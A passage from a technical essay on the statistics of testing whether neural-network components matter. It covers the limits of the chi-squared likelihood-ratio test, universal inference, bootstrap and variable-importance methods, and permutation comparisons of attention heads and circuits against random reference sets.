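$$\sup_t\,\max(Z_1\cos t + Z_2\sin t,\ 0)^2 = Z_1^2 + Z_2^2 .$$

This has the ordinary chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, so the correct cutoff is 5.99. An analyst who noticed only that the length is on a boundary might use 2.71 and would get 26% false positives.

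The analyst can remove the difficulty with polar coordinates by returning to the original weights and using the ordinary test. This works because the possible directions fill a complete circle in a two-dimensional plane. The shapes $\tanh(wx)$ don't fill a plane in this way, and no change of coordinates turns them into a fixed set of predictors.

### Conditions that deep networks violate

The theorem's null distribution may be a poor approximation for an attention head. Each of the theorem's examples tests at most two parameters, while a head in the smallest GPT-2 has 196,608 weights in its four matrices. The number of tested parameters isn't an obstacle in theory, but the theorem keeps it fixed while the sample grows. With so many weights, even a very large sample may be too small for the limit to be accurate.

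The theorem also allows the information matrix to lose rank only at isolated values of the unidentified parameters. In a deep network, it usually loses rank everywhere. For example, doubling a rectified linear unit's input weights and constant term while halving its output weight changes no prediction. Fixing the scale of each unit would remove that particular freedom. *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (2026) likewise says that directly testing whether certain columns of a weight matrix are zero is infeasible because the matrix isn't identifiable, and it derives a test under additional conditions.

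Surplus heads or units, which the task doesn't need, are harder to deal with because their parameters are also unidentified, even in the smaller model without the head under test. The theorem's main result for hypotheses that leave some parameters free requires the unidentified parameters to have no effect anywhere in the smaller model. But when the smaller network is refitted, a surplus head can have an output matrix of any size, and its query and key weights then affect the predictions. Surplus heads can fit noise in both networks, and subtracting one log-likelihood from the other may not cancel the effect.

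The theorem also concerns the highest likelihood over the whole permitted range, which trained networks rarely reach. Weight decay and early stopping may keep the weights in a range where the statistic has a stable distribution, but that distribution is specific to the training procedure and differs from the one in the theorem.

Like the earlier results, the theorem's null distribution assumes that the model is correct, but a language model only approximates the process that produces text. An analyst therefore can't assume that the usual cutoff is too low and just raise it. Searching over unidentified weights raises the statistic, but limited inputs and weight decay can keep it far below what the parameter count implies.

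## Tests that do not rely on the chi-squared limit

Several tests compare a model with and without a component but do not use Wilks' theorem to set the cutoff. Some work for almost any statistical model. Others were designed for neural networks, but they mostly test input variables instead of hidden units or attention heads.

### Universal inference

Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2019), in *Universal Inference*, proposed a likelihood ratio test with the same cutoff for every model. To test at level $\alpha$, the analyst takes these steps:

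1. Split the data at random into two parts, $D_1$ and $D_0$.
2. Fit the larger model to $D_1$, which gives the estimate $\hat\theta_1$.
3. Fit the smaller model to $D_0$ by maximum likelihood, which gives $\hat\theta_0$.
4. Calculate the likelihood $\mathcal{L}_0$ of both fits on $D_0$, and reject the smaller model if

$$U = \frac{\mathcal{L}_0(\hat\theta_1)}{\mathcal{L}_0(\hat\theta_0)} > \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

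At the 5% level, the analyst rejects the smaller model if the likelihood ratio exceeds 20, which means the larger model's log-likelihood must be more than 3.0 higher. If the log-likelihoods are −640.0 for the larger model and −644.2 for the smaller one, the ratio is about 67, so the analyst rejects the smaller model.

To see why the test is valid, suppose the null hypothesis is true and $\theta^*$ is the true parameter value. The smaller model contains $\theta^*$, so its best fit to $D_0$ is at least as good as the fit of $\theta^*$:

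$$U \le T = \frac{\mathcal{L}_0(\hat\theta_1)}{\mathcal{L}_0(\theta^*)}.$$

The estimate $\hat\theta_1$ depends only on $D_1$, so it acts as a fixed value when the analyst turns to $D_0$. The average of $T$ over possible data sets $y$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid D_1] = \int p_{\theta^*}(y)\,\frac{p_{\hat\theta_1}(y)}{p_{\theta^*}(y)}\,dy \le 1,$$

because the true density cancels and no density integrates to more than 1. Markov's inequality completes the proof. If a quantity is never negative and averages at most 1, it can't exceed 20 more than 5% of the time, since those cases alone would raise the average above 1. In general,

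$$P(U > 1/\alpha) \le P(T > 1/\alpha) \le \alpha .$$

The proof holds for any sample size. It doesn't require a parameter count, and it allows parameters that lie on a boundary or have no meaning under the null hypothesis. Any method can be used to fit the larger model, including one with weight decay or early stopping. A poor fit of the larger model makes the test less likely to detect a real effect but doesn't produce false positives.

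### The cost in power

The guarantee makes the test very cautious. Suppose the data are normal with a known variance, and the null hypothesis is that the mean is zero. If the data are split into equal halves, a nominal 5% test rejects a true null only about 0.1% of the time. To detect an effect 80% of the time, it needs about 3.3 times as much data as the ordinary test. This is within the range of 2 to 4 that *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) gives for regular models without nuisance parameters.

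The analyst can recover some of the power. Averaging $U$ over several random splits makes the result less dependent on one split and keeps the guarantee, because the average still has a mean of at most 1. The analyst can also draw a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and reject if $U$ exceeds $u/\alpha$. This version is more powerful, but two analysts with the same data and split can reach different conclusions. *Universal inference for variance components* (2025) uses it to test variances, for which zero is a boundary.

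Nuisance parameters make the cutoff harder to reach, because the smaller model's estimates of them are the best ones for $D_0$, while the larger model's come from $D_1$. In a regular model with equal halves, each nuisance parameter lowers $\log U$ by about 1 on average. With 100 nuisance parameters, the tested part would have to improve the log-likelihood by roughly 103 instead of 3 to reach the cutoff. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes work by Tse and Davison on improving the test's power in such cases.

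A flexible network can make the test useless. If the outcomes are discrete, such as words or yes-or-no answers, no model can give them a likelihood above 1. A smaller network that memorises $D_0$ has a likelihood close to 1, so $U$ can't reach 20 however much the missing component matters. In Zhou and Landsittel's simulations, some networks came close to this by nearly memorising 200 random outcomes. The analyst can limit the smaller network's weights, but the limit then becomes part of the null hypothesis.

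### When the smaller network is poorly trained

The proof requires the smaller model to fit $D_0$ at least as well as the true distribution does. If training stops too early, $\mathcal{L}_0(\hat\theta_0)$ is too low and $U$ is too high. Suppose the smaller model in the example above could have reached a log-likelihood of −642.0 but training stopped at −644.2. The correct ratio is then about 7 instead of 67, so the analyst should not have rejected the smaller model.

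An error of this size would be hard to notice, because a shortfall of 2.2 nats over 10,000 examples is only 0.00022 nats per example. Training can stop somewhat short of the smaller model's maximum likelihood, because the model only has to match the likelihood of the true distribution, which is usually lower. But the analyst doesn't know the true distribution's likelihood, so they can't check whether training has gone far enough.

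Wasserman and colleagues show that the test needs only an upper bound on the smaller model's maximum likelihood. Replacing $\mathcal{L}_0(\hat\theta_0)$ with a larger number can only lower $U$, so the guarantee still holds. For some statistical models, solving an easier optimisation problem gives such a bound. For a deep network with discrete outcomes, an obvious bound is a likelihood of 1, but with that bound the test can never reject.

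The null hypothesis also requires that some choice of parameters make the smaller network match the true distribution exactly. No language model does this, with or without the component, so rejecting the null hypothesis is correct but isn't evidence that the component matters.

### Simulating from the smaller model

The parametric bootstrap estimates the null distribution by simulation. The analyst fits both models to the data and calculates the likelihood ratio statistic $\lambda$. The fitted smaller model then generates $B$ artificial data sets, and the analyst fits both models to each of them to get the statistics $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_B$. The p-value is

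$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : \lambda_b \ge \lambda\}}{B + 1}.$$

If 30 of 999 simulated statistics are at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is 31/1,000, or 0.031.

The bootstrap uses all the data for both fits, so it usually has more power than universal inference. Wasserman and colleagues compared the methods on 200 observations, testing a single normal distribution against a mixture of two. The bootstrap detected the mixture more often, and both methods kept the false positive rate below the 10% target. But they note that nobody has proved the bootstrap valid for mixtures, even in large samples.

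The bootstrap simulates complete data sets, so it can approximate the statistic's distribution at the actual sample size even when the theoretical limit is infinite. Brazzale and Mameli warn that the limit is infinite for normal mixtures with unknown variances, so trying to simulate the limit itself would be totally misleading.

The simulated data have to come from the smaller model. If the analyst resampled the original observations instead, any apparent effect of the tested part would reappear in the simulated data, which would then not represent the null hypothesis.

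Even when the data are simulated from the smaller model, the bootstrap can give the wrong cutoff if a nuisance parameter is on or near a boundary. In the earlier example of two variances whose estimates have a correlation of 0.8, the correct cutoff is 3.71 if the nuisance variance is zero. The bootstrap gives this cutoff when the smaller model estimates the nuisance variance as zero, but when the estimate is positive by chance, the simulated cutoff moves towards 2.71. The geometry of this example keeps the false positive rate of a 5% test below about 6.2%, but collecting more data doesn't remove the error.

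An important advantage of the bootstrap over universal inference for neural networks is that the analyst can train on the simulated data with the same weight decay, stopping rule and number of steps as on the real data. The simulations then show how the statistic varies under this training procedure, even if training never reaches the maximum likelihood. They still depend on the fitted smaller network being a good substitute for the true data distribution. This can be a problem for language models, because text generated by a model without one of its heads differs from human text in many ways unrelated to that head.

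### Degrees of freedom that depend on the data

When parameters lie on a boundary, conditional tests avoid the need to calculate the weights of a chi-bar-squared distribution. Bertinelli Salucci and colleagues trace the idea to Susko, who proved in 2013 that the likelihood ratio statistic has an ordinary chi-squared limit conditional on the number of estimates on the boundary.

In the simplest version, the analyst fits both models and counts the tested parameters with positive estimates. If this count, $k$, is zero, the analyst doesn't reject the null hypothesis. Otherwise, the cutoff comes from a chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom. At the 5% level, the cutoff is 3.84 for one positive estimate and 5.99 for two, so a statistic of 4.5 is significant with one but not with two.

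The test rejects a true null hypothesis 5% of the time for each $k$ above zero and never when $k$ is zero. If $w_0$ is the probability that all the estimates are zero, the overall false positive rate is

$$0.05\,(1 - w_0).$$

With one parameter, $w_0$ is 0.5 and the rate is 2.5%, so the conditional test has no advantage over using 3.84 from the start. With ten parameters and uncorrelated estimates, $w_0$ is about 0.001 and the rate is almost exactly 5%, compared with about 0.4% for the ordinary test.

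This count can fail when nuisance parameters are also on the boundary, because the statistic may then have more degrees of freedom than the count gives, or may not follow a chi-squared distribution. Conditional tests also don't solve the problem of unidentified parameters. Most network weights can take either sign, so these tests are mainly useful for variances and for gates whose direction of effect was fixed in advance.

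### Fixing the unidentified weights

If some weights have no effect on the output under the null hypothesis, the analyst can choose their values before looking at the data. In the earlier example of a hidden unit that contributes $b\tanh(wx)$, fixing $w$ at 1 makes the usual cutoff of 3.84 correct for testing $b = 0$. The cutoff is also correct if $w$ is drawn at random, as long as the draw doesn't depend on the outcomes and the analyst doesn't keep drawing until a result is significant.

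The test is designed to detect only the chosen shape, so it can miss others. Suppose the inputs are standard normal and $w$ is close to zero, so the predictor is nearly a straight line, but the true contribution is a step at $x = 0$. The two shapes have a correlation of 0.80, so the test needs about $1/0.80^2$, or 1.6, times as much data as one that used the right shape. If the true contribution is the same for $x$ and $-x$, as with $x^2$, its correlation with $\tanh(wx)$ is zero for every $w$, and no amount of data would reliably reveal it.

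Drawing several units at random covers more shapes, which reduces the risk of missing the true shape completely. With ten units, each with its own input weight and constant term, the analyst fits ten output weights and tests them together with a cutoff of 18.3. Power falls if most of the ten shapes are irrelevant. Different random draws can also give different p-values, so the analyst should choose the number of draws and the rule for combining their p-values in advance.

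For an attention head, the analyst could fix the query, key and value matrices at values from a network trained on other data and test only the output matrix, which still has tens of thousands of weights. Testing a single multiplier on the head's trained output would leave only one parameter to test. A multiplier near zero would mean that the head doesn't help with those weights, although it might with different ones. The rest of the network also has to be fixed or identified, since surplus heads elsewhere would cause the same difficulty.

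### Wald tests in shallow networks

The Wald tests in *Investigating Statistical Inference and Covariate Effects in Shallow Neural Networks* still rely on a chi-squared limit, but they require only one fitted network because they don't compare two likelihoods. The paper also measures how often these tests give wrong results, both for all the weights from one input together and for a single weight.

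The simulations used six standard normal inputs, networks with two, four or six hidden units, and samples of 500, 1,000 or 2,000. Either five or three of the inputs affected the outcome. Each setting had 1,000 simulated data sets, and each network had ten random starts. In five of the six combinations of hidden units and relevant inputs, the nominal 5% test for an irrelevant input had a false positive rate between 3.5% and 6.4%. In the combination of six hidden units and three relevant inputs, the rates were much higher:

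| Sample size | False positives, whole input | False positives, single weight |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 48.9% | 19.4% |
| 1,000 | 32.0% | 14.7% |
| 2,000 | 29.9% | 12.8% |

The networks had the same number of hidden units as the true function, so surplus units don't explain the failure. The paper advises against a hidden layer larger than the input layer, but that advice wouldn't have prevented this failure, because the network had six inputs and six hidden units. The failure occurred when there were twice as many hidden units as relevant inputs, a ratio that an analyst testing which inputs are relevant doesn't know.

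The test for a whole input detected a relevant input at least 97.9% of the time, except with four hidden units and 500 observations, where the rates were 76.7% and 85.1%. The test for a single weight detected a real effect between 43% and 93% of the time. A single weight is harder to test because other weights from the same input can partly replace it.

The paper doesn't test hidden units directly. It reports that in networks with up to five hidden units, fitted to medical insurance data, no more than three units had both a significant incoming weight and a significant outgoing weight. It cites this as support for a smaller network. Cross-validation, which also favoured two units, is better evidence because the single-weight test isn't valid for the outgoing weight of a surplus unit.

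### The sieve quasi-likelihood ratio test

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *A Sieve Quasi-likelihood Ratio Test for Neural Networks*, compare two networks, one of which must ignore an input. A sieve is a series of models that become more flexible as the sample grows. Here the number of hidden units is the square root of the sample size, so 5,000 observations give 70 units. The statistic is

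$$\frac{n}{\hat\sigma^2}\big(\text{MSE}_{\text{without}} - \text{MSE}_{\text{with}}\big),$$

where MSE is the mean squared error on the data used for fitting and $\hat\sigma^2$ is the estimated noise variance. According to their theorem, the statistic has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom if the input is irrelevant.

In 500 simulations at each of five sample sizes, the network test had a false positive rate between 4.2% and 6.0%. With 5,000 observations, it detected inputs with nonlinear effects 81% to 93% of the time, while a linear regression test detected them at about its false positive rate. With 1,000 observations, the network test detected them at most 15% of the time.

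The proof of the theorem breaks down exactly when the null hypothesis is true. It measures an input's influence by the average squared slope of the true function with respect to that input, then approximates small changes in this quantity by its first derivative. Under the null hypothesis, the input is irrelevant, so the slope is zero everywhere and the derivative is zero too. The proof then divides by zero, because it divides by the size of the derivative.

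The good false positive rates may instead come from how Shen and colleagues trained the networks. They started the larger network from the fitted smaller one, set the extra weights to zero and used steps 300 times smaller. This may have limited how much noise the larger network could fit. They acknowledge that the choice of step size is crucial, which is a serious weakness in a test that is supposed to have a universal cutoff.

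### A test based on the fitted function

Horel and Giesecke (2019), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, also use the average squared slope, but they calculate it directly from a single fitted network. If $g_j(x)$ is the slope of the network's output with respect to input $j$ at the point $x$, the statistic is

$$S_j = \frac{g_j(x_1)^2 + g_j(x_2)^2 + \dots + g_j(x_n)^2}{n} .$$

If input $j$ has no effect, the true function's slope with respect to that input is zero, so the estimated slope should be small. The slope depends only on the function the network computes, so it doesn't matter if several sets of weights compute the same function. Horel and Giesecke use a second-order approximation because a first-order one gives a degenerate limit under the null hypothesis. Their limit is a mixture of chi-squared distributions, and they need simulation to find its cutoff.

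One paper tested the method on 250 data sets of 100,000 observations each. Seven of the eight inputs affected the outcome, and there was very little noise. The test detected all seven every time. For the irrelevant input, the false positive rate of a nominal 5% test was 35% with one way of calculating the cutoff and 0% with the other. The 0% rate shows that the second cutoff was too high, although the paper describes this result as perfect.

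In one of the fitted networks, the statistic was 0.0000042 for the irrelevant input and at least 0.01 for the others, so the problem was easy. The ranking of inputs is therefore more convincing than the p-values. Finding the cutoff also requires a bound on how rapidly the true function can vary, which the analyst doesn't know. Horel and Giesecke estimate this bound by adding inputs that contain only noise.

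### Accuracy after retraining without a variable

Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, define a variable's importance as the loss in predictive performance when the best possible predictor can no longer use it:

$$\psi = V(f_0) - V(f_{0,s}).$$

Here $V$ is a measure of performance such as accuracy, $f_0$ is the best predictor that uses all the variables, and $f_{0,s}$ is the best predictor without the variables in $s$. The analyst estimates $\psi$ by training one model on all the variables and another without those in $s$, then comparing their performance on held-out data.

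The importance $\psi$ can't be negative, because the best predictor could always ignore a useless variable, so zero is on the boundary of its possible values. An estimate can still be negative, since the trained models are imperfect and the test data are limited. The usual 95% confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works if $\psi$ is positive but fails if it is zero. The best predictors with and without the variable are then identical, and the usual source of random variation cancels.

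Chen, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Zipper*, illustrate this with the simplest possible model, which predicts an outcome by its mean $\mu$. The smaller model always predicts zero. With squared error, the importance of the mean is $\mu^2$, and its estimate is

$$\hat\psi = 2\,\bar Y_{\text{test}}\,\bar Y_{\text{train}} - \bar Y_{\text{train}}^2 .$$

Suppose the outcome has a variance of 1 and there are 5,000 observations for training and another 5,000 for testing. If $\mu$ is 0.5, the estimate of $\mu$ has a standard deviation of about 0.014. If $\mu$ is 0, the standard deviation is about 0.0005 and the distribution isn't normal. The average estimate is then also slightly negative, because the larger model has fitted some noise.

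A paired test on the held-out data compares the two models' errors on each example. At the one-sided 5% level, it would reject a true null hypothesis about 2.5% of the time in this example. If the larger model had ten irrelevant coefficients instead of one, the rate would be about 0.1%. Williamson and colleagues warn that with other learning methods the test can instead produce too many false positives.

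### Separate test data for the two models

The remedy that Williamson and colleagues propose is to measure the two models' performance on different observations. The two averages then vary independently, and their difference has an approximately normal distribution even when the importance is zero. The test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\hat V - \hat V_s}{\sqrt{\hat\eta^2/n_1 + \hat\eta_s^2/n_2}},$$

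where $\hat\eta^2$ and $\hat\eta_s^2$ are the variances of the two performance measures across examples, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of test examples. The analyst rejects at the 5% level if $t$ exceeds 1.645. To use the data more fully, the analyst can divide them into folds and train on all but one fold at a time, using half the folds to evaluate the larger model and the other half for the smaller one.

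Evaluating the two models on separate halves of the test set gives up the advantage of pairing. Suppose there are 10,000 test examples, each model's loss has a standard deviation of 1 nat, and the difference between the two losses on the same example has a standard deviation of 0.2 nats. A paired comparison has a standard error of 0.002 nats, while a split comparison with 5,000 examples per model has a standard error of 0.02 nats. If removing the variable raises the loss by 0.01 nats, the split test detects the increase only about 13% of the time.

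The method that Chen, Jia and colleagues call Zipper lets the two sets of test data partly overlap. If $\tau$ is the share of each set that is also in the other, the variance of the estimate under the null hypothesis is approximately

$$\frac{(2-\tau)(1-\tau)(\sigma^2+\sigma_s^2)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the total number of test examples and the two $\sigma^2$ terms are the variances of the models' losses. With $\tau = 0.9$, the standard error in the example falls to 0.0047, and the power rises to about 67%. The overlap can't be complete, because the formula would then give a variance of zero and the original problem would return. An overlap close to 1 is also risky in practice, since small training errors that the formula ignores can become larger than the variation it includes.

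Splitting the data can cause its own problems in more complicated settings. *A Variance-Based Test for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) tests whether a treatment affects some people more than others by comparing two variances. Errors in the estimated probability of treatment normally cancel between the variances. If that probability is estimated separately on each half of the data, the errors no longer cancel and the test becomes biased.

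All these methods also assume that the trained models approach the best possible predictors quickly enough as the data grow. If the smaller network trains badly, the variable will seem more important than it is, as with universal inference. The standard error measures variation between test examples but not between training runs.

### From input variables to components

The Wald, sieve and function-based tests all examine input variables, as does the retraining method of Williamson and colleagues. An input has the same meaning in every network, so the hypothesis that it is irrelevant is a statement about the data. A hidden unit does not keep the same meaning from one network to another, so in the Wald simulations the researchers had to reorder the hidden units and flip the signs of their weights before they could compare the same weight across networks.

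An important condition of the function-based test fails if an analyst treats a component as an input by freezing the layers before it and using their outputs as variables for the layers after it. Horel and Giesecke assume that the inputs can vary freely in every direction, but ten hidden units computed from six inputs can vary in at most six directions. The data then don't determine how the function responds when one unit changes and the others stay fixed.

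The definition of importance causes another difficulty because it compares the best possible predictors of any form. An attention head computes its output from activations that are still in the residual stream, so a predictor of any form could recompute whatever the head contributed. The head would then have zero importance even if the actual network couldn't work without it.

Testing a component requires comparing networks of a particular design. The framework of Chen, Jia and colleagues allows this because it only requires the smaller class of functions to be part of the larger one. The larger class could contain every function that a 12-head layer can produce within a given network, and the smaller class every function the layer can produce with 11 heads. This comparison tests the design claim, and universal inference and the parametric bootstrap can make it too. Extending these three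 methods from inputs to components is therefore justified if their training conditions hold, but extending the Wald, sieve or function-based tests is not justified as they stand.

### Computing cost

Most of the computation in these methods goes into training. The table shows how many training runs are needed to test each of the 144 heads in the smallest GPT-2, assuming 999 simulated data sets for the bootstrap and three folds for each model in the retraining method. One trained version of the larger model can be used to test all the heads.

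| Method | Training runs for one head | Training runs for 144 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | 0 | 0 |
| Universal inference, one split | 2 | 145 |
| Retraining with separate test data | 6 | 435 |
| Parametric bootstrap | 2,000 | 287,857 |

Bertinelli Salucci and colleagues note that simulation is often too demanding for routine use even with ordinary statistical models. With a large language model, the bootstrap is infeasible unless the analyst replaces full training with an approximation that needs much less compute. The Wald test needs only one trained network, but it also needs the covariance matrix of all the weights. For the 124 million parameters of the smallest GPT-2, that matrix would have about $1.5 \times 10^{16}$ entries and take up about 60 million gigabytes.

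In universal inference, the larger model can come from any procedure that didn't use $D_0$, so an existing language model qualifies if $D_0$ is new text that is independent of its training data. The analyst then only has to remove the head and train the rest of the network on $D_0$, starting from the existing weights. This takes one training run per head, on a data set that may be fairly small. But the smaller network can easily memorise a small $D_0$, and then the test can't reject. If the analyst stops training early to prevent this, the guarantee against false positives no longer holds.

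## Comparing a component with random components

Most of the tests above require a researcher to train at least one more network. A more common comparison takes less computation because it requires no further training. The researcher removes the component, then removes other components of a similar kind, and checks whether the first removal did more damage. These other components are called the reference set.

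### The permutation p-value

The researcher draws $N$ components at random from the reference set, or $N$ groups if the component under study is itself a group. If $k$ of these draws do at least as much damage as the component under study, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{N+1}.$$

The p-value formula is the one used in the parametric bootstrap, with random removals in place of simulated data sets. With 500 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002, which occurs when no random removal does as much damage as removing the component.

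The added 1 counts the component itself. If the component were another random draw from the reference set, it would be equally likely to take any of the $N+1$ ranks, and the p-value would be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives this control of false positives as the reason for adding the 1. Without it, a component that ranked above every draw would have a p-value of 0, which no finite number of draws can justify.

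The null hypothesis is that the component is an ordinary member of the reference set. The p-value therefore doesn't measure the probability that the network can do without the component, or how much performance drops when the component is removed. It also doesn't account for variation between inputs, because every removal can use the same test questions. Drawing more random components only makes the estimate of the component's rank more precise.

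A small reference set also limits how low the p-value can be. Each layer of the smallest GPT-2 has 12 heads, so a head compared with the 11 others in its layer can't have a p-value below 1/12, or 0.083. The limit falls to 1/144, or 0.007, if the head is compared with all 143 others in the model. This isn't a problem for groups of heads, since there are about 481 million ways to choose five heads from 144.

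### Tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed formal tests of this kind for circuits. They define a circuit as a set of connections, or edges, between attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Two of their six circuits came from compiled transformers whose algorithms were known, and these passed the tests of independence and minimality described below. Other researchers had found the remaining four in trained models:

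- the induction circuit, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, in a model with two layers;
- the name circuit, which handles the task with Mary and John in GPT-2;
- the greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73;
- the docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in the description of a Python function, in a model with four layers.

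Let $s(x)$ be the intact network's score on input $x$, and $s_{-C}(x)$ its score after the researcher removes circuit $C$. The damage $D(C)$ is the average squared difference between the two, so a removal that improves the score also counts as damage. Three of the tests concern removal:

| Test | Null hypothesis | The circuit passes if the test |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | $s_{-C}(x)$ is statistically independent of $s(x)$ | does not reject |
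| Minimality | Removing a given edge changes the circuit's score more than removing a reference edge does, over 90% of the time | does not reject for any edge |
| Partial necessity | $D(C)$ exceeds the damage from removing a random circuit at most 90% of the time | rejects |

The independence test comes closest to testing whether the circuit carries all the information the network needs for the task. If it does, the damaged network's score should be unrelated to the intact network's. Shi and colleagues measured the relationship with a statistic that also detects nonlinear dependence, then shuffled the intact network's scores among the inputs to see how large the statistic would be by chance.

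The minimality test required edges that were known to be unnecessary. To get them, the researchers added a random path to the circuit, assumed that the new edges did nothing useful, and removed one of them. Repeating this gave 10,000 reference edges for each of the two GPT-2 circuits and 1,000 for each of the other circuits.

The test for partial necessity compared the candidate circuit with 100 random circuits of the same size, at a significance level of 0.05. The candidate passed if removing it did more damage than removing a random circuit in at least 96 of the 100 comparisons. This was a binomial test of whether the candidate outranks more than 90% of the reference set. With 1,000 random circuits, outranking about 92% would be enough, whereas the permutation p-value would still require about 95%.

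These were the results for the four discovered circuits:

| Circuit | Independence | Minimality | Partial necessity, circuits from outside it | Partial necessity, circuits from the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Name | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Unclear | Pass | Fail |

The docstring result is unclear because Shi and colleagues contradict themselves. They list the circuit as minimal in their main results, but report in an appendix that fewer than half of its edges differed significantly from the reference edges.

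The published circuits that failed the minimality test contained many unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues removed edges from each circuit, starting with those that mattered least. The greater-than circuit still reproduced the model's behaviour just as well after losing about half its edges, and the name circuit could lose about a fifth with little effect.

Two further tests check whether a circuit can do the task alone. In the equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the circuit outscores the full model on between 40% and 60% of inputs. All four discovered circuits failed, outscoring the model on between 3% and 24% of inputs. The sufficiency test compares the circuit with random circuits. The name and greater-than circuits matched the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The other two did better than random circuits containing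 30% of the edges.

### When removing everything does less harm

Shi and colleagues removed connections in the name, greater-than and docstring tasks by replacing each connection's signal with the one from a similar prompt with different key words, such as 1901 instead of 1973 in the greater-than task. They then removed larger and larger random circuits, expecting the damage to eventually exceed the damage from removing the candidate circuit. It never did for the name and greater-than circuits, and removing the entire model did less damage than removing the circuit alone.

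Spoofing is a likely explanation. Replacing every signal is equivalent to running the network on the other prompt, so its signals remain consistent with each other. Replacing only the circuit's signals leaves the rest of the network responding to the original prompt, and the mixture can push the answer further from the original than the other prompt alone would. When Shi and colleagues zeroed the connections instead, the relative damage from removing the circuit fell steadily as the random circuits grew larger. They conclude that the damage from removal isn't enough to judge a circuit. A high rank can reflect a conflict between signals from two prompts as well as the loss of something the network needs.

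### Choosing the reference set

The docstring circuit passed the test when compared with random circuits drawn from outside it, but failed when compared with random circuits drawn from the whole model. The two results support different claims because they use different reference sets.

| Reference set | What a high rank supports |
|---|---|
| Any components, same number | Removing this group does more damage than removing most groups of its size |
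| Same number from each layer | The difference isn't explained by which layers the group is in |
| Similar size or variance of activations | The difference isn't explained by how much signal the removal deletes |
| Circuits from outside the candidate | The candidate's parts matter more than the rest of the network |
| Circuits from the whole network | The candidate matters more than random circuits that may share some of its parts |

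Overlap between the candidate and the random circuits makes the last comparison harder to pass, and sometimes misleading. If every edge in the candidate is essential, removing one does as much harm as removing all of them, so removing any random circuit that shares an edge with it does the same damage. Shi and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for their results with random circuits. A candidate could therefore fail the test because all of its edges are essential.

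Matching random components to the tested ones by number alone makes for a weak comparison, since removing attention heads from some layers is generally more harmful than removing them from others. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) zeroed heads cumulatively in several orders, such as by their similarity to human brain activity, and compared the results with five random orders. The random orders matched the number of heads but not their layers. Five random orders also can't give a p-value below 1/6, so they are only a rough guide, and the paper calls them a descriptive reference.

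Matching on the size of a component's signal can change the result considerably. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) reports that removing one head from the language model Gemma 4 31B did 2.8 times as much damage as removing heads with activations of similar size, but only 1.2 times as much as removing heads with output projections of similar size. This suggests that much of the head's importance is associated with how strongly it writes to the residual stream. Matching on that strength makes sense when testing whether the head matters because of the particular information it carries, but not when testing whether it matters more than other heads, because writing strongly may be how it comes to matter.

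In the same study, removing any of four heads of interest from a network that controlled a simulated walker lowered the score by 6 to 25 percentage points. Removing the control heads lowered it by 20 to 25 points, so even a 25-point drop was not strong evidence that a head was special.

Deleting a direction changes the activations more when they vary a lot along it, so deleting a probe's direction might reduce accuracy only because that direction carries much of the layer's variation. To test this, Jiang deleted random directions along which the activations' variance was within 20% of their variance along the probe's direction. The relative drop in accuracy was at most 0.004 in all 32 cases, so the amount of variation can't explain the larger drops from deleting the probes' directions.

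*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a different reference set, made of networks with randomised weights. The researcher applies the same explanation method to the trained and random networks, and checks whether the explanation fits the trained network better. This is a good test for a probe, which can sometimes find patterns in random activations, but a zeroing experiment would pass it too easily. A random network usually can't do the task, so zeroing its heads can hardly lower its accuracy, and nearly any drop in the trained network would look large by comparison.

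### One random draw is not enough

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, measured how much random groups of attention heads differ from each other. They studied models that answer questions about images, and looked for heads that attend to the relevant part of the image. They scored the heads in 12 ways and took the top 100 by each score. For each of these groups, they drew at least 20 random groups that matched its number of heads in each layer.

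One of their experiments steered the heads' attention towards the region that showed the right answer or towards a wrong one, and measured how much this changed the probability of the right answer. The discovered groups of heads scored between −0.30 and 0.17, while random groups scored between −0.34 and 0.84. No discovered group did significantly better than its random groups. Two earlier teams (Gandikota and Bau; Park and colleagues) had each compared their heads with a single random group. Because random groups can vary this much, the choice of group could have made the same heads look much better or much worse than random ones.

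The other experiment blocked the heads' attention to the image, which is a more limited removal than zeroing their whole output. Kadir and Sonntag drew 250 random groups for each of the two most important discovered groups. The random groups' effects hardly differed from one another, with an average close to zero and a standard deviation of 0.007, while the discovered groups had effects of 0.116 and 0.126. A researcher can't know in advance whether random groups will vary this little, but drawing more of them requires no training.

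For comparison, Keng and Sun removed ten random components one at a time in their tests on medical questions. When the model had to choose a term's definition, removing the most important head lowered the score by 6.49 points, while the most harmful random removal lowered it by 0.20. In a second task, the model had to decide whether a word was medical jargon. In a version with extra medical training, removing any one of the five top-ranked components lowered the score by at most 0.13 points, but removing one of the ten random components lowered it by 1.10. The ranking was based on how well each component could answer alone, which evidently did not predict how much the model depended on it for this task.

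### "Worse than random" and "necessary"

A component can rank above every random draw without being necessary in any strong sense. In Kadir and Sonntag's blocking experiment, the two most important groups of heads scored 17 to 19 standard deviations above the random average. Yet the model still gave the right answer a probability of about 0.88, compared with 0.995 before blocking. The model does depend on these heads, but it could mostly answer without their access to the image.

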